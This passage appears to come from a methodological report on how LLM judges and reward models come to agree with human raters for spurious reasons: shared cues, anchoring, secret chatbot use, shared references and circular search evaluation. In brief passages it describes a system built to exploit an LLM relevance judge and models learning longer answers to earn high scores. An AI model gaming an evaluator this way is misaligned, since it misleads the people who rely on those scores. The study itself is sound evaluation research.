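A new label can break the tie only if the balance between bias and true quality differs for the new labeller. Another reader with the same taste for long answers would not help. Yang and colleagues tested their system on FEVER, a set of factual claims to verify, using a different AI model as the arbitrator and having it search for evidence independently. The system made no labelling errors in that test.

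## Cues that sway human raters and AI evaluators alike

In the correlation model above, a shared cue adds bd to the agreement between a judge and a human, where b and d measure how strongly each responds to the cue. Length was the example there, but only experiments can establish which features of a text have this effect. A feature has it if human raters and the evaluator can both see the feature, it varies between the items in the validation study, and it moves human labels and evaluator scores in the same direction among answers of equal quality.

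Many known biases of AI judges fail this test. A judge that favours whichever answer comes first disagrees more often with people who don't, so the bias lowers its score in a validation study. Being equally harsh on every item doesn't change a judge's correlation with human scores. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 LLM judges score 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The judges' average scores differed by up to 219 points, yet every judge's correlation with the human scores fell between 0.47 and 0.56.

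The table sorts the best-known candidates by what experiments have found.

| Cue | People | AI evaluators | Likely effect on agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| List formatting | Favour it | Favour it about as much | Raises it |
| Label naming a human author | Favour it | Favour it more strongly | Raises it if both see the label |
| Length of ordinary answers | Favour it | Favour it | Raises it, perhaps through real quality |
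| Padding | Little or no preference | Mild preference | Little effect, or lowers it |
| Confident tone | Notice fewer errors | Accept more wrong answers that claim to be right | Probably raises it |
| Flattery | Mixed results | LLM judges favour it | Unclear |
| Jargon and vagueness | Favour them less | Often favour them | Lowers it |
| Plausible but wrong reasoning | Experts often catch it | Often accept it | Lowers it when experts label |
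| Overall impression (halo) | Present | Present | May raise it |
| Position of the answer | No matching preference if orders are randomised separately | Varies by judge | Lowers it |
| The judge's own text | No matching preference | Some judges favour it | Lowers it |

### Lists and author labels

The most direct test changes one cue and shows the same texts to people and evaluators. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this for length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They used GPT-4o to write pairs of answers that differed mainly in one of these features. People compared 100 pairs for each feature, and a majority vote of three people decided each pair. Four reward models and three LLM judges evaluated the same pairs.

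The models chose the list version in 89.5 percent of pairs, and the reward models' rate closely matched people's. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15 percent of these pairs, their lowest rate of disagreement for any of the five features.

A preference this strong can produce a lot of agreement even if neither rater compares the content. Suppose a person and an evaluator each choose the list 90 percent of the time and otherwise decide independently. They will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 percent of pairs. If the list comes first in half the pairs, each rater chooses the first option half the time, so chance agreement is 50 percent and kappa is (0.82 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 0.64.

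Author labels also influence both human raters and AI evaluators. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) took 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one short anecdote in many styles, and had GPT-4 write a rival version of each. They asked 556 people and 13 AI models which passage better matched the intended style. Some saw no author labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw the labels swapped.

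| Labels | People who chose GPT-4's version | Models' choices of GPT-4's version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Reversed | 61.5% | 64.1% |

The texts were the same throughout, so the labels caused the difference between the last two rows, which was 13.7 percentage points for people and 34.3 for the models. The models' bias persisted when the labels said only "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", so Queneau's fame probably doesn't explain it.

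These effects are statistically clear, but they would add little to the correlation between one person's choices and a model's. In a study that assigned the labels at random, d would be about 0.14 and b about 0.34, so the label would add about 0.05 (0.14 × 0.34) to that correlation.

The effect of a label on a judge also depends on the task. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), GPT-4o chose the first of two stories 78 percent of the time when the labels credited it to a human and the second to an LLM, and 62 percent of the time when the labels were swapped. For simple explanations, the figures were 45 and 41 percent. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the same pattern, with a gap of 22 points for stories and 6 for explanations. Judges may rely more on the label when there is less in the text to check.

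### Length

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal and colleagues found that answer length correlated with the preference labels in datasets used to train reward models. That could mean the labellers liked length or that the longer answers were better.

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, encountered the same ambiguity in judges' scores. They collected ratings from trained annotators and nine LLM judges for 5,364 answers and summaries. The judges tended to score longer texts higher, but this effectively disappeared after controlling for the human ratings, so the judges rewarded length only to the extent that the human ratings did. This could be because people and judges share a preference for length, or because the longer texts were better. The researchers use human ratings as their measure of quality, and they say their method assumes that people and judges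 share any preferences for length and style.

A better test is to add words without adding content. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment, models chose the padded version in 60.1 percent of pairs, a much weaker preference than for lists. Length was one of the two features on which the LLM judges differed most from people. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) had people compare 250 answers with versions whose wordiness an LLM had altered. The average rating for overall quality was 2.94, where 3 meant the two versions were equally good. People seem to care less about padding than about the length of ordinary answers, which suggests that they reward long answers partly for their extra content.

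The evidence on judges is less consistent. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) found that LLMs that rate search results respond to a passage's length even when its meaning stays the same. But Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict on MT-Bench, at most about 0.01 for any of their 21 judges. This correlation doesn't control for quality, so it could hide a preference for length if the longer answers were slightly worse. The judges also all used the same instructions. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that current judges share the strong length bias researchers reported in 2023.

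### Confidence, flattery and wrong reasoning

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking and colleagues varied how assertively models wrote and found that people noticed fewer factual errors in the more assertive answers.

Comments in code can similarly sway AI judges. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026) added the comment "correct code" to coding-contest programs whose correct verdicts were already known. GPT-4o then accepted 49 percent of the incorrect Python programs, up from 37 percent, and 92 percent of the correct ones, up from 85 percent. The comment made the judge more lenient in general but no better at telling good code from bad.

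Both findings suggest that confidence sways human raters and AI evaluators alike, but they come from very different texts, and a comment in a program is a much cruder signal than an assured tone in prose. To measure how much confidence increases agreement between the two groups, researchers would need to show both the same answers in confident and hesitant versions.

The results for flattery conflict. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues found that both people and preference models sometimes favoured a well-written answer that echoed the user's views over a correct one. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment, people chose the flattering version only about half the time, while the LLM judges chose it in roughly 75 to 85 percent of pairs. Participants could answer "tie", and the scoring formula appears to count ties as votes against the flattering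 version, so the figure for people may somewhat understate how much they liked flattery.

The reward models chose the flattering answer about as often as people did, yet they disagreed with the human majority on roughly 40 percent of the pairs. If both had chosen at random, they would have disagreed on 50 percent. Similar average rates are therefore weak evidence that models and people respond to the same cue, because they may be choosing the flattering answer in different pairs.

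Plausible but wrong reasoning could also deceive both human raters and AI evaluators. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) studied feedback that LLMs wrote on 366 faulty programs by school students. Human experts and 14 LLM judges marked each piece as valid or invalid. Most LLM judges recognised more than 96 percent of the valid feedback but less than 25 percent of the invalid feedback, which included wrong suggestions and comments on code the student had not written.

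The experts had rejected all of this invalid feedback, so the judges' leniency lowered agreement in these cases. But the experts' labels define what counts as invalid, so if wrong feedback convinced both an expert and the judges, the study would record it as valid feedback that the judges correctly accepted. The experts also worked carefully, spending an estimated 200 hours on the feedback from five of the models. Raters with a few minutes per item would probably miss more of the errors that the judges miss.

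### Overall impressions

The halo effect is the tendency for an overall impression to influence scores on separate qualities. For example, a teacher who admires an essay's argument may also overrate its spelling. If an AI judge is swayed in the same way, its spelling scores will agree with the teacher's even if neither has checked the spelling.

Sunkavalli measured halo in an audit, fixing the hypotheses and analysis before collecting data. The planned comparison suggested that AI judges had at least as much halo as trained human raters, but the two groups scored different essays with different rubrics. A later check used the same two sets of English essays and the same traits for both groups. It measured how strongly a rater's trait scores still correlated after a statistical model accounted for essay quality and rater severity.

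| Essay set | LLM judges, median (range) | Two trained human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 (0.07 to 0.36) | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 (0.27 to 0.58) | 0.53 and 0.59 |

Human raters and AI judges both showed a halo effect, and no judge showed a stronger one than the more halo-prone human. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the same human raters had values between 0.00 and 0.26 when Sunkavalli analysed them without the judges. Asking for each score in a separate call roughly halved the median halo in six cheaper judges, from 0.31 to 0.16, so part of the effect seems to come from requesting all the scores at once.

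Halo raises agreement only if people and judges overrate the same essays, and these figures don't show that they do. On set 8, where both people and judges had more halo, the best judge's total scores correlated at 0.69 with one human rater's, compared with 0.62 between the two human raters. This could be because the judge and that rater shared an overall impression of the essays, or because the judge's scores had less random error than a person's.

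Another hint comes from Petrova and Burden's validation study, in which the judge and the human raters often gave similar scores but ticked different behaviours on a list to support them. The researchers compared the judge's ticks with those of most human raters using F1, a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the judge ticks most of what people ticked and little else. F1 was 0.69 for good behaviours and 0.11 for bad ones.

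If the judge and the raters had based their scores on the same specific observations, they should have ticked more of the same boxes. If they had shared only an overall impression and added reasons afterwards, their scores would be similar but their ticks would differ. Petrova and Burden mention other possible causes, including ambiguous descriptions of the behaviours and the design of the rating form. Clear failures were also a small part of the sample, so the 0.11 figure may be based on few cases.

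### Biases of the judge alone

Some AI judges favour an answer because of where it appears. In Norman and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the two positions almost equally often, while Qwen 3 8B chose one of them about 69 percent of the time. This bias normally lowers agreement with people. However, it could sway people and the judge in the same way if both saw the answers in the same order and people also favoured that position. Randomising the order separately for people and the judge prevents this.

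A judge's preference for its own writing usually lowers agreement too. Spiliopoulou and colleagues estimated how much higher a judge scores its own answers than other models' answers that people rated equally highly. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both scored their own answers higher. The difference was only about 0.02, with most average scores between 0.90 and 1.0, but it was enough to change the order of two strong models. Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower.

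This method finds only the part of the preference that human raters do not share. If they also like the way GPT-4o writes, they will rate its answers higher, and the calculation will count the difference as quality.

Xu and colleagues found that AI judges also respond to notes attached to an otherwise identical answer. Llama 3.1 8B lowered its score by an average of 1.56 points out of 10 when a note said that most reviewers had found the answer unhelpful, and by 0.94 points when a note linked the author to a negatively viewed group, such as extremists. Human raters who compared answers with and without such notes considered them equally good.

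However, the human raters saw both versions side by side, so they could tell that only the note had changed, whereas the judge scored each version separately. People who saw only the version with the bad reviews might also have marked it down. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out that such notes sway both human raters and AI judges in ordinary validation studies, where raters see each answer once.

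### How an evaluator acquires a human taste

A cue can sway both human raters and AI evaluators for two reasons. Both may respond to the text itself in the same way, as when they miss a mistake deep in a long calculation. Or the evaluator may have learned to respond to the cue when it was trained on human preferences.

Reward models are exposed to the second route by construction. Developers usually train them with the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two answers' rewards into a probability that people prefer the first:

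P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Training adjusts the rewards until these probabilities fit the labellers' choices as closely as possible. Those choices are the only information about quality that training uses. If labellers favour lists, a model that gives lists extra reward will fit the data better than one that rewards only quality.

Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from the data used to train their four reward models. When only one of the two answers contained a list, labellers chose that answer 65.5 percent of the time. If the answers are otherwise equally good, the formula gives that probability when the list adds 0.64 to the reward. The answers with lists may have been better on average, so the extra reward may be partly deserved, but a reward model would learn it either way.

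Human raters' biases can also reach LLM judges, though less directly, because developers commonly train general-purpose LLMs on human preferences. Haverals and Martin suggest that this training is one source of the models' bias against writing labelled as AI-generated.

Retraining shows that training data influences these preferences. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models on extra examples in which the rejected answer contained jargon, vagueness or another of the five features. Disagreement with people fell by 17.1 percentage points for jargon and 22.8 for vagueness, while performance on a general benchmark hardly changed. For lists, however, disagreement rose from 12.6 to 17.3 percent, because the original models had favored lists about as much as people did and the retraining removed some of that shared preference. In an ordinary validation study, the models would appear to have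 become worse at judging lists, whether or not lists made the answers better.

An evaluator can also exaggerate a preference it learned from human labels until people no longer share it, which can lower its agreement with them. In the training data, when only one answer contained jargon, labellers chose that answer just 54.4 percent of the time, but the trained reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the jargon test pairs. Across all five features, the average correlation between a feature and the choice of answer was 0.36 for a strong reward model and −0.12 for people. Part of the gap may arise because the test pairs isolated each feature, which made it easier for people to notice.

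### When a cue carries real information

Other cues besides length can also be fair signs of quality. A list may be easier to follow, and bad reviews are some evidence of a bad answer. Treating all agreement based on such cues as spurious will underestimate the evaluator.

Xu and colleagues ran their second set of human comparisons to test this objection. They reason that if competent people also gave lower ratings to answers with bad reviews attached, the judge's lower scores might be a sensible use of evidence. But human ratings can't settle the question alone, because by the same reasoning, any mistake that people and judges share would also count as sensible. Researchers also need to know how well the cue predicts quality in the answers they are evaluating.

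Even when a cue is informative, a human rater and an AI evaluator who both rely on it can agree more often than they are right. Suppose 40 of 50 long answers are complete, but only 10 of 50 short ones are. If both judge completeness by length alone, each will be right about 80 answers. They will also agree on all 100, so comparing their labels won't reveal the 20 mistakes they share. Length may also stop being informative if a developer trains a model to earn high scores and it learns to write longer answers that are no more complete.

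Whether a cue is legitimate also depends on the question raters answer. A reader may reasonably find a story more meaningful because a person wrote it, and Haverals and Martin cite literary theories that treat authorship as part of a text's meaning. But they asked raters which passage better matched a style such as Cockney or a sonnet, and the answer doesn't depend on who wrote the passage.

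## Human labels influenced by the evaluator or by a common reference answer

A person and an AI evaluator can favour the same cue even if neither has seen the other's verdict. Contamination is more direct when the evaluator's output helps to produce the human label, or when both verdicts depend on the same reference answer. Medical researchers use the term "incorporation bias" for a similar fault, in which a new test's result is part of the diagnosis used to check that test.

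### Suggested labels

To save time, researchers sometimes show people a model's label and ask them to correct it. People tend to stay close to the first plausible answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara measured this effect in an experiment with 410 crowd workers (*Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, 2025). In the main part, workers read 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about health and COVID-19 vaccination, and marked which of 20 themes each contained. A theme counted if at least three of five workers chose it. One group worked unaided. The other groups saw GPT-4's suggestions as a plain list, as a list described as coming from AI, or as options already highlighted on the form.

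Majorities of unaided workers chose 40 percent of the labels that GPT-4 suggested. When workers saw the suggestions, majorities chose 81 to 87 percent, depending on the format. They therefore accepted roughly seven or eight in ten of the suggestions they would otherwise have left out. Telling workers that the suggestions came from AI did not prevent this.

Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B against both kinds of human label, using F1.

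| Human labels used as the standard | F1 for GPT-4 | F1 for Llama |
|---|---|---|
| From unaided workers | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| From workers who saw that model's suggestions | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The models' own labels were the same in both rows. For one theme, trust in community organisations, GPT-4's score rose from 0.28 to 0.82.

The assisted labels were not necessarily worse. The themes were subjective, unaided workers often disagreed, and a suggestion could have drawn attention to something a worker had missed. But even helpful suggestions inflate agreement. To see this in World A of the correlation model, suppose each labeller sees the judge's score and moves their own score 30 percent of the way towards it.

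| World A | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Judge–human correlation | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Human–human correlation | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| Validity of one person's labels | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Validity of the judge | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The labels improve slightly, because averaging two noisy scores removes some of the noise. The judge's correlation with people rises by 0.16 even though the judge hasn't improved. People also agree more with each other, so comparing the judge's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other won't reveal the problem. In the experiment, all five workers chose 8 percent of GPT-4's suggestions when the form didn't highlight them and 38 percent when it did.

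The easiest safeguard is to hide the model's label until the person has recorded an answer. A team that needs assisted labels for other purposes can still collect a smaller, unaided set for validation. Labeling without assistance may add little time per item. Workers took 54 seconds per excerpt unaided and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's suggestions, although the assisted groups also rated the suggestions. Schroeder and colleagues note that experts might be harder to sway than crowd workers.

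### Labellers who use AI without saying so

Hiding the judge's verdict from labellers does not keep their labels independent if one of them pastes the item into a chatbot. Suppose five people label each item as pass or fail, and each matches the judge 70 percent of the time, independently of the others. Their majority vote then matches the judge on 84 percent of items. If one labeller secretly copies answers from the model behind the judge, and that model gives the same verdicts as the judge, agreement rises to 92 percent. Whether or not the judge is right, it rises to 97 percent with two such labellers.

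A labeller who uses a chatbot can inflate the judge's score even when the chatbot and the judge are different models. When Schroeder and colleagues compared GPT-4's labels with Llama's, F1 was 0.62, higher than either model reached against unaided workers, so a labeller who relied on one of these models would tend to make the other look better.

Researchers may not be able to detect this influence from agreement statistics. He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, replaced one person at a time in a group of labellers with an LLM and recalculated agreement (Krippendorff's α). They then used an equivalence test to check whether the difference was small enough to ignore. The LLM passed on film ratings from MovieLens (p = 0.004), but not on statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact (p = 0.155).

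If a labeller secretly used that LLM on a task like the film ratings, the group's agreement would barely change. The LLM might not stand out on PolitiFact either, because the failure to prove equivalence there doesn't establish a difference. If several labellers used the same model, agreement could even rise, and researchers might take the increase as a sign of careful work.

The easiest safeguard is to instruct labellers not to use AI and ask them afterwards whether they did, with a promise that an honest answer won't affect their pay, but this relies on their honesty. A stronger check is to have a few people label a small sample under supervision, without access to a chatbot. If the remote labellers agree with the judge much more often than the supervised ones do, copying from a chatbot is one possible reason.

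### A shared reference translation

Many evaluations give people and the automated evaluator the same reference answer, as the *LongDS-Bench* audit did. Machine translation researchers have disagreed about how much this matters. In their field, people who can't read the original text often rate a machine's translation by comparing it with a human one. Automatic metrics such as BLEU, which counts overlapping sequences of words, also use a human translation. If the raters and the metric both penalise good translations for being worded differently from the human one, they will agree more than they should.

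Fomicheva and Specia (2016), in *Reference Bias in Monolingual Machine Translation Evaluation*, tested whether people's ratings of a translation depend on the reference they are shown. Four groups of five English speakers rated the same 100 machine translations from Chinese on a five-point scale, and each group saw a different human translation as the reference. The machine output "But all this is beyond the control of you" averaged 3.4 in the group whose reference read "But all this is beyond your control", and between 2.0 and 2.8 in the other groups, whose references expressed the idea differently.

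Across all 100 translations, the groups' average scores ranged from 1.98 to 2.74. Pairs of raters with the same reference had an average kappa of 0.197, compared with 0.163 for pairs with different references. Fomicheva and Specia concluded that the reference strongly biases raters.

Ma, Graham and colleagues (2017) disputed this in *Further Investigation into Reference Bias in Monolingual Evaluation of Machine Translation*. They found that the earlier study had miscalculated its confidence intervals for kappa, and that the corrected intervals overlapped. They also argued that the groups' averages could differ because some raters are stricter than others. Even within one group, individual raters' averages differed by up to 0.97 points, more than the 0.76-point gap between the highest and lowest group averages.

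The second argument is weaker than it looks, because averages of five people should vary less than individuals do. Even if every group had been as varied as that one, differences in strictness would typically spread four group averages over only about 0.4 points. So the choice of reference probably did affect the scores. But it would raise people's correlation with a metric only if it changed which translations they prefer, not just how strictly they rate.

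Ma and colleagues tested this more directly. Professional translators corrected each machine translation using the original text, without seeing the reference. Crowd workers then rated the uncorrected translations in two rounds, once against an ordinary reference and once against the corrected version. The corrected version should differ from the machine translation only where the translation was wrong, so raters using it should not penalise unusual but accurate wording.

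| Correlation with ratings against the corrected version | Chinese to English | English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| People's ratings against an ordinary reference | 0.885 | 0.854 |
| BLEU scores | 0.399 | 0.588 |

They found no significant evidence of reference bias in people. This is better evidence than the small difference in kappa, and it makes a large bias unlikely, at least when researchers average 15 or more ratings per translation, as they did. People seem to depend much less on the reference's wording than BLEU, which depends on it heavily, and this limits how much agreement the wording can add.

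The reference can also be wrong. In one of the few cases where the two human ratings diverged sharply, people had marked down a good translation because of an error in the reference. Ma and colleagues expected such errors to be rare. But *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) reports that in data from WMT, an annual machine translation competition, annotators found errors in 19 to 87 percent of reference segments between 2022 and 2024, depending on the language pair. In 2024, the human reference did not rank first in any of the three language pairs the paper examined.

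Metrics often fail to detect such errors. Kim and colleagues replaced names in references, for example changing the painter Vicente Siso to Pablo Picasso. The two most robust metrics scored the same machine translation higher against the wrong reference than against the original in 23 and 27 percent of segments. A person who sees only the reference can't tell that the name is wrong either.

Fomicheva and Specia recommend showing raters the original text instead of a reference translation. Their five bilingual raters, who saw the original, had a kappa of 0.190, so they agreed about as well as raters who shared a reference. When there are too few bilingual raters, a cheaper option is to give people one reference and the metric another, from a different translator. This keeps one translator's mistake from affecting both scores, unless the other translator makes the same mistake.

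Human raters may also penalize an answer for differing from the reference they see, even if the evaluator uses a separate one. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) raises this concern about the German-to-English contest at WMT 2019. Raters compared both the machines' output and a second human translation with the first human translation, and may have marked the second human translation down simply for being different.

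### Tuning a judge on its validation labels

The labels can also influence the judge. Developers commonly try several prompts or rubrics, keep the version that agrees best with their human labels, and report that agreement as validation.

Part of the reported figure is then due to luck. Suppose a developer tries 20 prompts on 50 labelled answers, and each prompt would match the human labels on 80 percent of answers in the long run. If the prompts' chance errors are unrelated, the best of the 20 will match about 90 percent of the 50 labels on average. With 500 labels, it would match about 83 percent. Similar prompts tend to make the same errors, so the inflation is usually smaller than this, but it grows with the number of prompts tried.

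The easiest safeguard is to set some labels aside before tuning begins and use them once, to test the final version. This prevents chance matches with the tuning labels from inflating the measured agreement, but it doesn't correct for tuning the judge to the labellers' preferences. For example, a developer might notice that people gave higher scores to answers with lists and add "reward clear structure" to the rubric. The judge would then also agree more with new labels from the same people, whether or not the answers with lists were more accurate.

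Held-out labels also offer little protection if the model saw them during training. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) warn in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* that LLMs trained on public test collections can create an illusion of quality. Labels collected on new items after the model's training avoid this problem.

### Circularity in search evaluation

Researchers evaluate search engines with test collections, which are sets of queries and documents labeled for relevance. People traditionally supplied these labels, but LLMs now supply many of them. Dietz and colleagues report that Microsoft uses OpenAI's models to assess relevance for Bing, and that some researchers also have LLMs write the queries. Search systems also use LLMs to reorder their results, so the same model may help rank the results and then grade them.

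Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, studied this problem with data from TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations. An earlier analysis of the same data had compared how people and an LLM judge called Umbrela ranked 75 search systems. The rankings had a Kendall's τ of 0.89, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The earlier researchers concluded that Umbrela could replace people.

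Clarke and Dietz had entered a system that ordered its results by an LLM's relevance judgements and was designed to exploit this kind of judge. It ranked fifth according to Umbrela and 28th according to people. They then simulated what would happen if every system reordered its results using Umbrela's labels and Umbrela graded the reordered results.

| Systems compared | τ between people and Umbrela, original systems | τ after every system uses Umbrela |
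|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |

Among the top five systems, τ fell to −0.40, so people and Umbrela disagreed about the order of seven of the ten pairs. NDCG measures, from 0 to 1, how well a system places relevant results near the top. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 on NDCG with Umbrela's labels, but 0.68 to 0.72 with human labels.

The systems also scored higher on human labels after their results were reordered, so Umbrela's labels contain information about relevance. But they can't provide an independent check on a system that has already used them.

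The simulation is an extreme case, because every system used the exact labels that later graded it. The human rankings are based on only 27 queries, and systems that share a final step become more alike and harder to rank. Most of the disagreement among the top 20 existed before the simulation. The inflated scores are therefore clearer evidence of circularity than the fall in τ.

In this case, human labels exposed the inflation, but they might not have if the assessors had only reviewed Umbrela's labels. Dietz and colleagues call uncritical approval of an LLM's labels the rubber-stamp effect. If it occurs, the system, the judge and the human standard can all depend on the same model.

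They recommend keeping one family of models for evaluation only, though different families may still share training data. They also advise comparing the judge's individual labels with people's, as well as comparing how each ranks the systems. In one study they cite, the rankings matched perfectly while agreement on individual labels was as low as 0.12. The cheapest check on circularity is to have people label a sample of results, including some from the top systems, without seeing the LLM's labels.

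### What blinding leaves in place

In *Tiny Moves*, Dobrowolska, Hintzen and colleagues (2026) planted errors in descriptions of biological pathways, asked AI systems to repair them, and used GPT-4o to judge whether each error remained. The paper clearly states that two biology experts labelled 20 of the same cases without seeing the judge's labels or each other's. The judge's agreement with the experts (Krippendorff's α) was 0.90 for one and 1.00 for the other.

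On a harder task covering 27 steps from five pathways, α between the judge and an expert ranged from 0.35 to 0.70, while the experts' agreement with each other ranged from 0.63 to 0.93. Labellers who had seen the judge's answers might have accepted them and so hidden this gap.

The experts used the same prompt and reference pathways as the judge, so an error in the prompt or the pathways could mislead both the experts and the judge. As with the sealed scores at AT&T, blinding doesn't remove preferences that the raters and the judge share.

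Hiding the judge's scores from a human rater also doesn't remove the rater's own expectations. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, tested whether LLMs warn users that a correlation may not be causal, and predicted that they would warn users less often when giving business advice. Claude Opus 4.7, the judge, scored 480 responses for caution. Okumura then scored 50 of them without seeing the judge's scores, and the two sets of scores had a kappa of 0.786.

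Okumura wrote the rubric and was the only human rater, and all 50 responses were business advice from Claude Opus 4.7 itself. The paper acknowledges these limits. A rater who expects little caution in business advice may give it lower scores, even without seeing the judge's scores. A second rater who knew neither the prediction nor who wrote the rubric would have been a stronger check.

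## Checking evaluators against standards drawn from other information

An evaluator and human raters can make the same mistakes when the same text or image misleads them, even if the raters never see the evaluator's scores. To find those mistakes, researchers need an independent standard, based on information the evaluator did not have. The most direct test is to score the evaluator on the same items against both the independent standard and human labels made from the same information the evaluator had. If shared errors have inflated its agreement with people, it should score lower against the independent standard.

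Medical imaging provides some of the clearest measurements, because a better scan of the same patient can show what an ordinary image missed.

### Two X-ray images of the same teeth

Apical periodontitis is inflammation around the tip of a tooth's root. It can appear as a dark patch in the bone on a periapical radiograph, the ordinary X-ray image dentists use to look for it. Because the image is flat, other anatomy can hide the patch. Cone-beam computed tomography (CBCT) produces a three-dimensional image. In a study of human cadavers, a single digital radiograph revealed 27 percent of the cases that tissue samples confirmed, and CBCT revealed 89 percent.

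*Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) examined 44 studies of AI systems that look for this disease. In 33, the reference was a person's reading of the same image the AI received, and in one the reference was impossible to determine. Eight studies used an independent reference, but two of those recorded how treatment turned out years later, so only six tested whether the AI could detect existing disease. The other two studies combined a reading of the image with further information. The review did not follow a systematic protocol, so these proportions may not hold for the whole field.

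As an example of the problem, the review cites two studies of Diagnocat, a commercial platform. Issa, Jaber and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnostic Test Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence in Detecting Periapical Periodontitis*, compared its results with two people's readings of the same radiographs and reported a sensitivity of 92.3 percent. Allihaibi, Koller and Mannocci (2025), in *The detection of apical radiolucencies in periapical radiographs*, compared its results with CBCT scans and found 47.9 percent. Alkhattab and Bokhary warn that the studies also differ in size, patients and conditions, so the choice of reference may not explain the whole 44-point gap.

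The higher figure, 92.3 percent, is also very uncertain. Issa and colleagues used 20 radiographs showing 60 teeth, and the figure corresponds to 12 of 13 diseased teeth. Its 95 percent confidence interval is about 64 to nearly 100 percent.

Allihaibi and colleagues' data allow a fairer comparison. Two endodontists (specialists in root canal treatment) read the same radiographs as Diagnocat, without seeing its results or the CBCT scans. Two others had read the scans. The scans showed lesions in 121 of the 339 teeth, which divide as follows:

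| Teeth with a lesion on CBCT | Diagnocat found it | Diagnocat missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Endodontists found it on the radiograph | 57 | 22 |
| Endodontists missed it on the radiograph | 1 | 41 |

The endodontists also saw lesions in five teeth where the scans showed none, and Diagnocat flagged none of those five. Its sensitivity was therefore 68 percent (57 of 84 lesions) with the endodontists as the reference and 48 percent (58 of 121) with CBCT as the reference. Changing only the reference lowers its sensitivity by 20 points, less than half the gap between the two published figures. The rest could be due to chance, since 68 percent lies within the smaller study's confidence interval. It could also be due to easier teeth in the smaller study, since nearly all the teeth in the larger one were molars, which are hard to read on a flat image.

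Diagnocat found only one of the 42 lesions that the endodontists missed. If its errors had been independent of theirs, it would have found about 20 of those lesions, and its apparent sensitivity would have been about 45 percent, slightly below the true figure. Because the misses were shared, its apparent sensitivity was instead far above the true figure.

Specificity was nearly the same against the endodontists' labels (96 percent) and against CBCT (95 percent). The shared errors were all missed lesions, as one would expect if some lesions are not visible on the radiograph.

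An ordinary validation study against the endodontists' labels would have made Diagnocat look almost as good as a specialist. It agreed with the endodontists on 88.8 percent of the teeth, with a kappa of 0.68, while the endodontists' kappa with each other was 0.73. Measured against CBCT, Diagnocat's kappa works out to 0.48, and its accuracy was 78.5 percent, compared with 86.1 percent for the endodontists.

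### Estimating what a same-image study conceals

When researchers have only same-image labels, they can still ask what the true sensitivity would be if the AI did nothing but imitate its human readers. Alkhattab and Bokhary use this formula:

true sensitivity = s·h + (1 − t)(1 − h)

Here s and t are the AI's sensitivity and specificity measured against the human reader, and h is the reader's own sensitivity to the disease. The first term covers the cases the reader finds, and the second covers the cases the reader misses, which the AI is assumed to flag only as often as it raises false alarms.

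If the reader finds 27 percent of cases, and the AI has an apparent sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 98 percent, the formula gives 0.90 × 0.27 + 0.02 × 0.73, or about 26 percent. Alkhattab and Bokhary present this as a scenario, not a correction, because an AI might detect lesions that people overlook, or miss the same lesions as people even more often than the formula assumes, and same-image data can't show which is true.

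The Diagnocat study has the data to check the formula. The formula predicts a true sensitivity of 46 percent from the endodontists' labels, close to the 48 percent found using the CBCT scans, so Diagnocat performed much as an imitator would. Allihaibi and colleagues suggest this is because it learned from radiographs that experts had labelled, and therefore inherited their limitations.

However, the error can go in either direction, depending on how strongly the AI's errors are related to those of its reference, as the covariance formula for pass/fail labels showed.

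### When the same labeller trains and tests the model

A study of early tooth decay separates the effect of the reference from the effect of the training labels. In *Accuracy of deep learning-based AI models for early caries lesion detection*, Gonzalez-Valenzuela, Mettes and colleagues (2025) trained seven versions of a model on radiographs of extracted teeth. Three versions learned from the labels of one dentist each, three from different ways of combining the dentists' opinions, and one from micro-CT, a high-resolution three-dimensional scan.

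The researchers then tested each model on 370 new radiographs, first against the kind of labels it had learned from and then against micro-CT. They measured AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen decayed surface a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Training labels | AUC, same kind of labels | AUC, micro-CT | Sensitivity, same kind of labels | Sensitivity, micro-CT |
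|---|---|---|---|---|
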